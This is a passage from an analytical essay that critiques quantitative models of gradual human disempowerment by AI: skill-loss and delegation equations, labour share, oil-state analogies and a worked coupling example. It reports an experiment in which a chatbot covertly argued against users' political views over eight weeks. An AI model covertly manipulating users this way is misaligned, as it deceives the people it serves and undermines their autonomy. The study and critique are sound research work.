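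*Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) links human thinking, the quality of shared data and the capability of AI models in three equations. Wu and colleagues report that above a critical level of reliance on AI, a healthy equilibrium becomes unstable and the system degenerates. But with the linear control rules used in their simulation, all three equations are linear at any fixed level of reliance. The system then has only one equilibrium, which is stable at every level of reliance above zero and gets steadily worse as reliance rises, with no tipping point. They located their threshold where the slope of the data-quality curve changes most. They describe the work as conceptual and not quantitatively validated, but it makes testable predictions, such as falling variety in human writing.

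### Values borrowed from other fields

*The Human Utility Factor* (2026), a model of automation and welfare, fixes its main parameters at representative values instead of calibrating them. It notes that a fuller version would need either time-series evidence on how automation changes inequality or a model of bargaining between workers and owners of capital.

Sahoo goes further in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (2026), which gives numerical values for two couplings. His equation for the capacity of human institutions to contest AI decisions, C, is

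C next year = C × (1 − 0.08D − 0.09U)

where D is the share of decisions delegated to AI and U is 1 if the capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. With these values, capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years. With low values it takes 40 to 50 years, and with high values 8 to 12.

The two coefficients come from studies of outsourcing, privatisation and memory, which often support them only weakly. For a monthly skill loss of 10% to 20%, Sahoo cites a paper titled "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory". He also treats some monthly rates as yearly. For example, he uses a 10% to 15% monthly decline in people's ability to correct AI to support a yearly rate of 10% to 15%, although a monthly loss of 10% compounds to 72% a year.

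Sahoo tests the model against US federal spending and reports that prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. He also puts prevention at 86% of all federal spending in 2007. That would make the whole budget about $174 billion, but it was more than $2 trillion.

He argues that only the timing of the collapse is uncertain, because capacity collapsed in all three scenarios. However, no term in the equation can raise capacity. As long as institutions keep delegating a fixed share of decisions, capacity shrinks towards zero for any positive coefficient, so changing the coefficients could only change when it collapses.

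### A model of skill and delegation

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, made a more serious attempt to fit a model to data. It concerns skill, which is narrower than influence, but people who can no longer do a job are badly placed to supervise the AI that does it. The model follows human capability H and the share of tasks delegated to AI, D, both between 0 and 1:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

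dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

The first equation gives the change in capability. People learn at a rate α, but only on the tasks they still do themselves, 1 − D. Learning is slow when existing skill H is very low, because it depends on H plus a small constant ε of 0.01, and it slows again near mastery. The last term is forgetting, which happens at a rate β on the tasks people delegate.

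In the second equation, K is the AI's capability. Delegation rises when K exceeds H, at a speed set by γ. Social pressure δ adds to delegation as the average person's delegation, D̄, increases. The two equations form a reinforcing loop in which delegation erodes skill and lower skill makes delegation more attractive.

#### Four forgetting rates, four observations

Park and colleagues fitted β separately for four skills, using one observed loss for each:

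β = −ln(1 − loss) / time

They describe the resulting rates, from 0.002 to 0.047, as spanning a factor of about 25. But some of the rates are per session, some per week and some per month, so they must be converted to a common unit before they can be compared. The source does not give the spacing of the school sessions, so the table uses an assumed spacing of one week.

| Skill | Loss | Exposure | Published rate | Rate per month | Implied loss after a year |
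|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School exams | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session | 0.20 | 91% |
| Endoscopy | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.020 per week | 0.085 | 64% |
| Navigation | 30% | 36 months | 0.010 per month | 0.010 | 11% |
| Aviation | 38% | 240 months | 0.002 per month | 0.002 | 2% |

The endoscopy rate is about 43 times the aviation rate. The exam rate is about 100 times the aviation rate, and would be about 700 times with daily sessions. These rates therefore give almost no guidance to a modeller who wants a general forgetting rate for a society that uses AI.

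The observations also measure different things. The students who had used GPT-4 scored 17% below a control group, but they may have learned less rather than forgotten anything. In aviation, 38% of pilots failed certain tasks in a simulator. Park and colleagues treat this as a 38% fall in average capability, arguing that nearly all the pilots could once do the tasks. They inferred the navigation figure from a correlation between GPS use and spatial memory. The endoscopy study is the closest match for the model, since it measured how well 19 experienced doctors detected growths without AI after 12 weeks of using it.

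Each rate reproduces its own observation exactly, just as DICE's damage curve passes through its anchor point. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a fit to a single observation has no degrees of freedom. They see the exercise as valuable because one set of equations works in four fields, but since each field has its own rate, almost any equation for decline would have fit.

The functional form matters as much in these models as in climate models. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) assumes that unused skill drifts towards a default level, which need not be zero, and calls its equation for this drift a modelling choice rather than an empirical claim. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) assumes that workers who are at least as good as the AI lose no skill.

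Suppose endoscopists' skill declines towards 70% of its original level instead of zero. A curve with that floor can also fit the 21% loss at 12 weeks. After a year of full reliance, it leaves 70% of the skill, while the curve without a floor leaves 36%. One measurement is not enough to distinguish the two curves, but adding a second after a year probably would be.

#### The fit to school test scores

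Park and colleagues' main test uses mathematics scores from PISA, the OECD's international survey of 15-year-olds. They used 102 scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with each country's internet adoption as a measure of delegation. With three shared parameters, the model explained 94.6% of the variation. Separate straight lines for each country explained 98.1% but needed 30 parameters. Park and colleagues' model scored better on the BIC, a standard measure that penalises extra parameters.

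The 94.6% is less impressive than it looks. Three shared parameters cannot give Finland and Indonesia different scores in 2003, so the model must start each country from its own level, and much of the variation lies in those lasting differences between countries. A more revealing test would compare the model with the assumption that each country keeps its first score.

Internet adoption is also a poor measure of how much mathematics students delegate. The average OECD score fell by 28 points, 17 of them after 2018, a period that includes the pandemic's school closures. Park and colleagues point out that the decline began before then and that it was steeper in countries with more internet use, but they accept that this does not establish the cause. The data also end in 2022, before students had ChatGPT.

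A good fit across countries can leave a model's dynamics untested. *Candidacy and Trigger* (2026) used country data to test a similar set of linked equations about social hierarchy. The model matched the differences between countries but failed to predict changes from one year to the next, the kind of prediction a disempowerment model mostly needs to get right.

#### Where the collapse comes from

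Park and colleagues simulated 100 people for 200 steps at each level of AI capability and reported the average human capability at the end. Their most striking result is that this average collapses suddenly as AI improves.

| AI capability K | Human capability at the end |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

They put the threshold at about 0.85 and estimated K for real systems by dividing AI scores on four professional tests by expert scores. GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in 2025. If the threshold were real and the tests measured K well, AI would have crossed it more than three years ago. But a simulation step has no fixed length in real time, so nobody can say when the collapse should appear.

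Very little of the 0.85 comes from data. Park and colleagues set social pressure to 0.5 because they regard peer effects as moderate, and the scope parameter to 0.7 because they judge that current AI can do about 70% of the cognitive tasks in professional work. Scope appears in neither of the published equations, so they don't show how it affects the result. The baseline rates are 0.05 for learning and 0.03 for forgetting, while the PISA data gave 0.013 and 0.004.

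Park and colleagues show that, in the equations alone, a society with full skills and no delegation stays stable at every K below 1. They attribute the lower threshold to random variation, which pushes some people into dependence early.

The threshold also depends partly on how skilled people are when the simulation begins, which no study measured. The simulated people start with a capability of about 0.8 and delegate about a tenth of their tasks. From there, the published equations, solved at the baseline rates without random variation, already produce a collapse at K = 0.85. If people instead start with a capability of 0.95 and delegate 2% of their tasks, the same equations produce a full recovery.

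Park and colleagues defend the threshold by showing that it changes little when the model's parameters vary. As they raised the forgetting rate from 0.01 to 0.10, the threshold stayed between 0.825 and 0.915. It stayed within a similar range when they changed learning, social pressure, scope and adoption. They conclude that any system with this kind of learning and forgetting will have such a threshold.

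This shows that the result doesn't depend on one particular parameter value. But the forgetting rates from aviation and PISA, and the PISA learning rate, are below the range Park and colleagues tested, and they expect a higher threshold where forgetting is slow. They also note that the published ranges come from an earlier set of runs with different baseline values. More importantly, varying the parameters doesn't test the equations, and they say the threshold comes from the form of the equations. They call it "a model-derived hypothesis rather than an established empirical fact".

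The claim that the collapse is irreversible is weaker still. Park and colleagues say that people who had lost all their skill would need about 2,000 steps without AI to regain half of it. Solving their equation gives about 92 steps, and elsewhere in the paper they report a recovery time of 78. At the baseline rate, full delegation halves a skill in 23 steps. Recovery therefore takes about four times as long as the loss, which makes the problem serious but not permanent.

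Their policy result is more useful because it depends less on the exact threshold. At K = 0.9, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI raised final capability from 0.16 to 0.31, and requiring two-fifths raised it to 0.53. The size of these gains depends on the same assumptions, but their direction is well supported. In the school study, students whose AI tutor gave hints instead of answers did not fall behind.

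### What a persuasion experiment can measure

Experiments give the cleanest evidence for a coupling because the researcher decides who gets the treatment. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly assigned the voters to three groups. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income for eight weeks, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these groups had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

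| Treatment | Shift in attitude, standard deviations | Shift in support, percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

A modeller who needs a coupling from AI to public opinion could therefore choose between two values from the same experiment that differ by a factor of ten or twenty, though both are probably about right for what they measure. The open conversation measures how far AI can move people who have agreed to discuss the subject, while the result of the covert treatment also reflects how seldom the subject comes up.

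The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations, and 40% of that group never saw a mention, even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings for it.

But exposure explains only part of the gap. Among people who received the covert argument because of the treatment, the estimated shift was only 0.068 standard deviations. The covert mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open treatment.

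It is therefore better to model this coupling as two numbers: how often people meet persuasive content and how much each encounter moves them. The first number could rise a great deal in a society that relied on AI for news, advice and company. In the experiment, people whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, against 0.78 for those with the fewest, and were no more persuaded. The groups differed by only about one conversation over eight weeks, so the comparison can't show the effect of several a day.

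The treated users noticed some bias and were less willing to keep using the chatbot. This gives a company a reason for restraint, but only while its users can easily leave, which would be harder in a more dependent society. AI might also change what everyone in such a society read and discussed. The experiment would miss that effect because it compared people living in the same country at the same time, and treated and untreated people would change together. Panel regressions miss the harm from a globally hot year in much the same way.

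### Jobs, wages and labour's share

Some effects of AI on work are already measurable. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues as finding that unemployment rose by 16% in early-career jobs exposed to AI, with no change for experienced workers. This is useful evidence for a coupling from AI to entry-level hiring, but it does not show what happens when AI can also do the experienced workers' jobs. A hiring slump in one group is also weak evidence about the income of workers as a whole.

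Modellers of labour's share of income still rely mainly on theory. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) calculates that 10% more AI capital raises output by about 1.4% but wages by only about 0.35%, so labour's share falls by about 1%, for example from 60% to 59.4%. The share would rise instead if AI and labour were not close substitutes. The estimate applies only near the calibrated economy. If the same proportional effect held at any scale, AI capital would have to grow several hundredfold to halve labour's share, but AI that could do nearly every job would probably be a much closer substitute for labour.

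Wages and labour's share of income can move in opposite directions. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in all twelve industrial economies it examined, technology that lowered labour's share would raise wages. Workers might welcome this, and a model that measured human influence by wages would show that influence rising. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this outcome, in which people grow richer while their part in running the economy shrinks. Before any labour data can help, a modeller has to decide whether wages or labour's share matters for political power.

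The next link, from labour's share to tax revenue, is easier to estimate. Irwin and colleagues quote a formula by Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most revenue a government can raise from labour, as a share of GDP:

maximum labour tax revenue = s / (1 + es)

Here s is labour's share and e measures how strongly the taxable labour base shrinks in response to tax. If e is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the maximum revenue falls from 46% of GDP to 26% when labour's share drops from 60% to 30%, and to 5% when the share drops to 5%. At a very low share the choice of e hardly matters, because revenue from labour cannot exceed labour's income. The formula does not model how a government treats citizens whose taxes it no longer needs.

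### Oil states as a historical analogy

For that last link, most authors use the example of countries that depend on oil and other natural resources. According to the resource-curse hypothesis, such countries tend to have weaker democracy, development and civil liberties. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a corresponding "intelligence curse", in which automation would have similar effects in advanced economies. Kulveit and colleagues suggest two mechanisms: people who pay little tax take less part in politics, and a government with its own income can buy the loyalty of elites and the army.

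The oil-state analogy has an important advantage over the experiments because it covers whole states over decades. It also includes the outcome that matters, how governments treat people they depend on less. But oil states differ widely. *Resolving the automation paradox* points to Norway, a democracy that puts its oil profits into a fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, so the effect of resource income may depend heavily on the institutions already in place. A single coupling estimated from all oil states would average over that difference, and an established democracy that grew rich from AI might behave more like Norway than like the average.

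Some accounts of the analogy also conflate living standards with political power. Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is hard to reconcile with the extensive public services and many public jobs that oil revenue pays for in Saudi Arabia and Oman. These two countries are better evidence that a government can keep its citizens fairly well off while giving them little political power.

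Political effects may also take decades to appear. Kulveit and colleagues mention South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments needed educated workers, invested in schooling, and gave way to democracy about two generations later. If political influence responds that slowly, ten years of data on AI and labour's share of income could show no political effect even if the eventual effect were large. The historical cases can suggest a direction and a plausible delay, but only for states that still need human soldiers and officials.

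### The record of AI forecasters

Experts can also estimate couplings directly, and their forecasts about AI can be checked much sooner than forecasts about the climate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares a survey's median forecasts with the results. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. For simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was on a test of cybersecurity skills, where forecasters underestimated the score by 20 percentage points.

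Other forecasters have a more mixed record. The State of AI Report, an annual review, makes about ten predictions a year and grades them itself. Of the 69 graded since 2018, 33 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed. This record is hard to compare with the survey's because some of the predictions may have been deliberately bold, and forecasters can raise their hit rate by choosing safer questions.

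These records are most useful for setting a model's inputs, such as the K in Park and colleagues' equations, and less useful for setting its couplings. Someone who correctly predicts next year's mathematics scores has shown an understanding of AI progress, but may know little about how courts, parties or armies will respond to it.

Howard and Sylvan could not use performance weighting for climate damage, but AI forecasters could at least supply the test questions it requires. The questions would have to be closely related to the coupling. For example, an analyst could ask how much of a ministry's casework AI will handle in two years, and how often officials will overrule it. Experts who answered these accurately would deserve more weight in forecasts of delegation over the next few years, but their answers about a state that runs almost entirely on AI would still be extrapolations.

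## A worked example of setting a coupling for an AI model

A modeller who cannot find an estimate for a coupling still has to put something in the equation. This example builds one coupling, the effect of labour's share of income on the political influence of ordinary citizens. The labour-share figures are real, but every number about influence, feedback strength or policy is invented, because the example is only meant to show how much each choice changes the answer.

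### Defining the two quantities

Labour's share is the easier one to define. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics defines it as the percentage of output that workers receive as compensation. The US share has already fallen by about 11 points, from 63.9% in the first quarter of 2000, according to Popular Information's *a new low for american workers*, to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau's *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*.

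Other definitions give different levels. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses Commerce Department figures for pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income. A modeller who took the starting level from one series and the latest level from the other would overstate the fall by about three points.

Political influence has no official definition. Geoff Coyle worked for decades in system dynamics, the simulation of feedback loops in organisations and societies. In *Qualitative Modelling in System Dynamics*, Coyle (1999) asked what a score of 0.5 would mean for a company's ability to carry out its contingency plans. It could mean that half the plans work, or that all of them half work. An influence score of 50 out of 100 is just as ambiguous, because half the citizens might have lost all their influence or every citizen might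 have lost half of theirs.

Suppose the index measures how much a policy's chance of adoption rises when public support for it goes from 30% to 70%, with the value in 2000 set to 100. Researchers could at least try to measure this rise, but the index would miss some kinds of influence, such as the power to decide which policies a parliament discusses.

### From an anchor to a curve

Now suppose that a 10-point fall in labour's share cuts the index by 2%. Nobody has measured this effect, and simply comparing the declines in labour's share and the index since 2000 would not give a reliable anchor. Gulf Daily News reports that weaker unions and globalisation helped to drive the long decline in labour's share. Weaker unions could also reduce workers' political influence directly, and a modeller who relied on the comparison could wrongly attribute that loss to the fall in labour's share.

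The anchor also takes capital ownership as given. *Resolving the automation paradox* warns that democratic governments could become less stable if workers own little of the capital stock. At the same labour share, citizens might keep more influence if they owned much of the AI industry.

With x as the fall since 2000 in percentage points, a simple family of curves through the anchor is

loss = 2% × (x / 10)ⁿ

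where n is 1 for a linear curve, 2 for a quadratic and 3 for a cubic.

| Fall in labour's share | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 20 points | 4% | 8% | 16% |
| 30 points | 6% | 18% | 54% |
| 50 points | 10% | 50% | 250% |

A 50-point fall would leave workers with about 14% of output. For a fall that large, the cubic gives a loss of more than 100% of citizens' influence, which is impossible. The cubic passes 100% at a fall of about 37 points, so modelling larger falls requires a bounded form.

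There are several ways to add a bound. Older versions of DICE divided output by one plus the damage term, and the same method works here. Another option is an exponential, in which the share of influence left is 0.98 raised to the power (x/10)ⁿ. Both pass through the 2% anchor but give different values at 50 points.

| Loss at a 50-point fall | No bound | Division | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
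| Linear | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| Quadratic | 50% | 34% | 40% |
| Cubic | 250% | 72% | 92% |

The bound removes the impossible result but adds another choice that must be made without evidence. With the cubic, citizens keep 28% of their influence under one bound and 8% under the other.

Doubling the anchor to 4% doubles every result in the unbounded column. For a 50-point fall, moving from linear to quadratic multiplies the result by five, because the fall is five times as large as the one at the anchor. For a 20-point fall, the same change only doubles the result. So a study that measured the anchor exactly would still leave most of the uncertainty about a 50-point fall.

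The starting year also matters. On the quadratic curve, another 10-point fall in labour's share from today's level lowers influence by 6.4 points if the modeller measures the decline from 2000, but by only 2 points if they measure it from 2026. The linear curve gives about 2 points either way. DICE measures warming from 1765, before people had emitted much carbon dioxide, but labour's share has no such natural starting point.

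All of these curves are smooth, but the real relationship may not be. Barrage and Nordhaus note that their quadratic omits thresholds that might appear at 1.5°C or 2°C, except those covered by the tipping-point study they used. Political influence could easily have a threshold too. A government might need its citizens' cooperation until AI can staff the police and the army, and hardly need it afterwards. A 2% loss at 10 points does not show where that threshold would be.

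### Joining two couplings

Citizens with less influence may also find it harder to get laws that protect jobs and wages, which would reduce labour's share further. Let a be the points of influence lost for each point of labour's share, and b the points of labour's share lost for each point of influence. If AI first lowers labour's share by one point, influence falls by a, labour's share falls by another ab, and so on. By the feedback formula used for climate sensitivity, the total fall in labour's share is

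total response = 1 / (1 − ab)

Suppose a modeller can say only that each coupling lies between 0.7 and 0.95, which are again invented values.

| a | b | ab | Total response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 3.0 |
| 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.68 | 3.1 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 10.3 |

The top of each range is only 36% above the bottom, yet the response runs from about 2 to about 10.

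The shape of the first curve determines whether a loop this strong is possible. On the linear curve, a is always 0.2, so even with b at 0.95 the total response is only 1.2. On the quadratic curve, a is the slope, 0.04x, which grows as labour's share falls. The slope reaches 0.7 at a fall of 17.5 points and 0.95 at about 24. If b were 0.8, ab would reach 1 at a fall of about 31 points. From there on, the formula gives no finite answer because each round of losses is at least as large as the last, and something outside the equations has to stop the losses.

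In larger models, several couplings may affect the same quantity, and the result then also depends on how the modeller combines them. Suppose citizens' influence depends on the government's need for workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and AI halves all three. Citizens keep 12.5% of their influence if the modeller multiplies the effects, but 50% if only the worst effect counts. Coyle describes models with as many as ten such multipliers, and multiplying ten halvings would leave about a thousandth of the influence instead of half. Multiplying can also count one loss twice, since most workers are taxpayers.

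*When All Models Are Wrong*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that climate models' ranges of results tend to widen as modellers join more processes together. We should expect the same when a disempowerment model links the economy, the state and culture.

### What the modeller can report

If both couplings lie between 0.7 and 0.95 and the loop is linear, the loop's response is between 2 and 10. The stated result should include these conditions, because a reader who sees only "2 to 10" will take it for a range of real outcomes.

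*Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) recommends also stating how likely it is that reality falls outside the model's range. In its example, climate models produced a 90% range for global temperature in 2100, but the IPCC's 2013 report gave the real temperature only about a two-thirds chance of falling inside it. Those models rest on well-tested physics, so someone modelling political influence could hardly justify more confidence.

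**Ranking policies**

Suppose labour's share will fall by 40 points in total if governments do nothing. A law to slow automation would limit the fall to 20 points, but the new powers it gives officials would reduce citizens' influence by 3 points.

| Curve | Influence lost without the law | Influence lost with the law |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 8 | 7 |
| Quadratic | 32 | 11 |
| Cubic with exponential bound | 73 | 18 |

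The law does better on all three curves, so a government could choose it without knowing which curve is right. This holds as long as the law costs less than 4 points. At a cost of 5 points, the law does slightly worse on the linear curve and much better on the other two, so the choice depends on how much the government wants to avoid the worst mistake.

But a ranking that holds for the tested curves may not hold for others. Citizens could plausibly lose most of their influence early, with little left to lose later. A curve with n at 0.5 has that shape, and it gives a loss of 4 points without the law and 5.8 with it, which reverses the ranking.

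**The next thing to measure.** Thompson and Smith suggest looking for a model's "Relevant Dominant Uncertainty", the part that modellers should improve first. In the loop, learning that a is 0.7 would narrow the response to between 2 and 3, leaving little need to measure anything else. Learning that a is 0.95 would leave a range of 3 to 10, so measuring b would become urgent. For the curve, evidence from places where labour's share is already very low would be more useful than a better estimate at 10 points.

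Rennels and colleagues did this kind of analysis for climate models and traced most of the regret in their 100 model versions to two components, the damage function and the projections of population, growth and emissions. They expect research on those two to change their results the most. Such a finding is probably the safest thing to take from a model with guessed couplings, since it directs research rather than forecasting anything. It can still mislead if the model leaves out the coupling that matters most.

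### Working rules from the climate record

The history of damage functions suggests six rules for anyone who has to set a coupling this way.

1. **Publish the anchor and its source.** Pindyck could expose the circular anchor in the 2008 version of DICE because Nordhaus had cited his source. Here the entry would read "2% at 10 points, invented".
2. **List judgemental adjustments separately.** Nordhaus's ad hoc increase to his 1991 estimate carried over into later studies. In DICE-2023, he and Barrage list their adjustment on its own, so a reader who rejects it can subtract it and use a loss of 2.62% at 3°C.
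3. **State the valid range, and build it into the model.** Barrage and Nordhaus put their warning in the text of the paper, where a user of the equation can miss it. Thompson and Smith describe forecasting systems that show a "purple light" when users should not interpret the output as usual. In this example the light would come on at a fall of about 11 points.
4. **Run rival functional forms.** Weitzman's curve nearly matches DICE at 3°C but not at 6°C, a gap that varying ψ₂ alone would never have revealed.
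5. **Ask several disciplines, and keep their answers apart.** Nordhaus's trimmed mean left out every natural scientist in his survey. A survey on political influence needs political scientists and historians as well as economists and AI researchers, with enough people from each field that no group vanishes in the averaging.
6. **Check whether the sources are independent.** Howard and Sterner had to remove many duplicates from the published damage estimates. It also helps to rerun the analysis without each source in turn, as critics of the retracted Nature paper did.

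Following the rules makes a mistake in a coupling easier to find, but it does not make the coupling correct. Barrage and Nordhaus largely followed the first three rules, and the loss at 6°C in their model is still an extrapolation.

They work better if outsiders can run the model. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an integrated assessment model of AI automation, simulates investment, automation and growth, and has an online sandbox where anyone can change the parameters and policies. A similar tool for political influence should also let users change the curves, since their shape matters more than the anchor in this example.

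### Where the analogy with climate breaks down

The rules come from climate modeling, which has the advantage that temperature has a unit, thermometers all over the world measure it, and physical laws limit what a model can do. Sterman (2002), in *All Models Are Wrong*, used one of those laws, the conservation of matter, to find an error in the 1992 version of DICE. Nordhaus had estimated that 64% of emissions stay in the atmosphere at first, but the model dropped the other 36% instead of moving it into the sea or plants. Later versions account for this carbon.

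Modellers can't use a law of that kind to find mistakes in a model of influence. If citizens lose 10 points, companies or officials may gain them, or a deadlocked government may leave everyone with less. A modeller could assume that total influence stays constant, but that would also be a guess.

Publishing a forecast can also change the coupling that the modeller tried to measure, because people may react to it. A published climate damage function does not change how the atmosphere behaves, although farmers and governments may adapt. If a respected model predicted that citizens would lose half their influence, unions and voters might organise to prevent it, or a government that wanted fewer constraints might act before opposition formed. Officials could also game the index by following public opinion on minor policies and ignoring it on important ones.

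In another respect AI modellers are better off, because their evidence can arrive much sooner. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) gives labour's share every quarter as an index, with 2017 set to 100. The index fell from 95.5 in the first quarter of 2026 to 93.7 in the third, a drop of about one percentage point of output in half a year. If that pace continued, the total fall since 2000 would reach 20 percentage points in about four years, compared with about twenty years at the average pace since 2000.

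At 20 points, the linear, quadratic and cubic curves give losses of 4%, 8% and 16%, which could be distinguished with a reasonably accurate index. The climate equivalent of 20 points is 3°C of warming, which is about sixty years away at the current rate.

Early evidence has limits, though, because influence may respond only after decades, as in South Korea and Taiwan, and a good fit at 20 points would not reveal a threshold at 40. Thompson and Smith call a task "weather-like" if forecasters can check many predictions against outcomes, and "climate-like" if they cannot. Predicting how influence responds to the next few points of labour's share may turn out to be weather-like. Predicting it for a state that no longer needs its citizens is climate-like, and Thompson (2025) argues in *Escape from Model Land* that confidence in climate-like predictions has to rest on expert judgement of the assumptions.

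### Whether to use numbers at all

Because setting the couplings takes so much guesswork, a modeller might prefer to draw the loops as a diagram and leave the couplings without values. System dynamics researchers have argued about this choice since the 1980s.

Sterman argues that estimating an important variable by judgement is more scientific than leaving it out for lack of data. He quotes Jay Forrester, the founder of system dynamics, who wrote in 1961 that omitting such a variable gives it an effect of zero, "probably the only value that is known to be wrong". The US court that rejected a zero value for carbon emissions reasoned similarly.

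The Systems Thinker's *Modeling “Soft” Variables* adds that a steady, unbiased error in measuring a variable like staff morale does fairly little harm, whereas leaving the variable out may remove a whole feedback loop and cause errors that grow over time. This is true of weak loops, but when ab is near 0.9, a small error in either coupling changes the answer a great deal. Guessing carelessly at a strong loop can therefore be as misleading as leaving it out.

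Coyle's best evidence for the other side is a 1977 simulation of the collapse of the Classic Maya civilisation. It was based on an archaeological theory that rulers whose prestige was under threat ordered more monuments, which took labour away from farming, and responded to the resulting hunger by building even more. Coyle thought the diagram was useful because it showed that the theory could produce a collapse.

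To run the simulation, the researchers assumed that monuments last 1,000 years and that the rulers averaged past construction over 75 years, for which Coyle found "not a shred of evidence". In the simulation, about 3 million people die within ten years. By around the year 820 the population is effectively zero, with an average age of eight months, although millions of Maya live in Guatemala today.

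Diagrams can also help people make decisions. Coyle drew a diagram of hospital care for elderly psychiatric patients, many of whom went home, got worse and came back. It showed doctors and administrators that longer stays might either delay the next admission or make patients more dependent. He could not have put reliable numbers on these effects, but the diagram led him to suggest a committee to review waiting lists and lengths of stay every few months.

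Forrester's argument does not quite answer Coyle, because a link without a number is still in the diagram. It is effectively set to zero only when someone makes a decision from the quantified parts alone. That is a danger with AI, because economists can already model automation and growth, and a government could easily treat their results as a full account of AI's effects.

Homer and Oliva (2001), in *Maps and models in system dynamics*, replied that simulation is almost always worth doing. Coyle (2001), in *Rejoinder to Homer and Oliva*, found that they agreed on a good deal and differed mainly over how much the numbers add. In the System Dynamics Society's *Models, Maps, and Levels of Evidence*, Jack Homer later proposed a compromise based on how medical researchers grade studies. A model earns an A if there is strong evidence for both its structure and its behaviour over time, a B if there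 is strong evidence for only one, and a C if there is strong evidence for neither. A diagram can get a B at best, because nobody can test its behaviour. Homer accepts that a simulation without enough evidence may be no more reliable than a good diagram.

By that standard the labour-share example is a C. The calculation was still useful because it showed that the answer depends more on the curve's shape than on its anchor, and that a loop of two plausible couplings can multiply a shock by 2 or by 10. A verbal account of the same loop would not have shown either. Even guessed numbers are useful for checking an argument, but they are much less useful for predicting when citizens would lose half their influence. For questions like that, it is probably better to give a government a diagram with no numbers until someone has measured at least one of the couplings.
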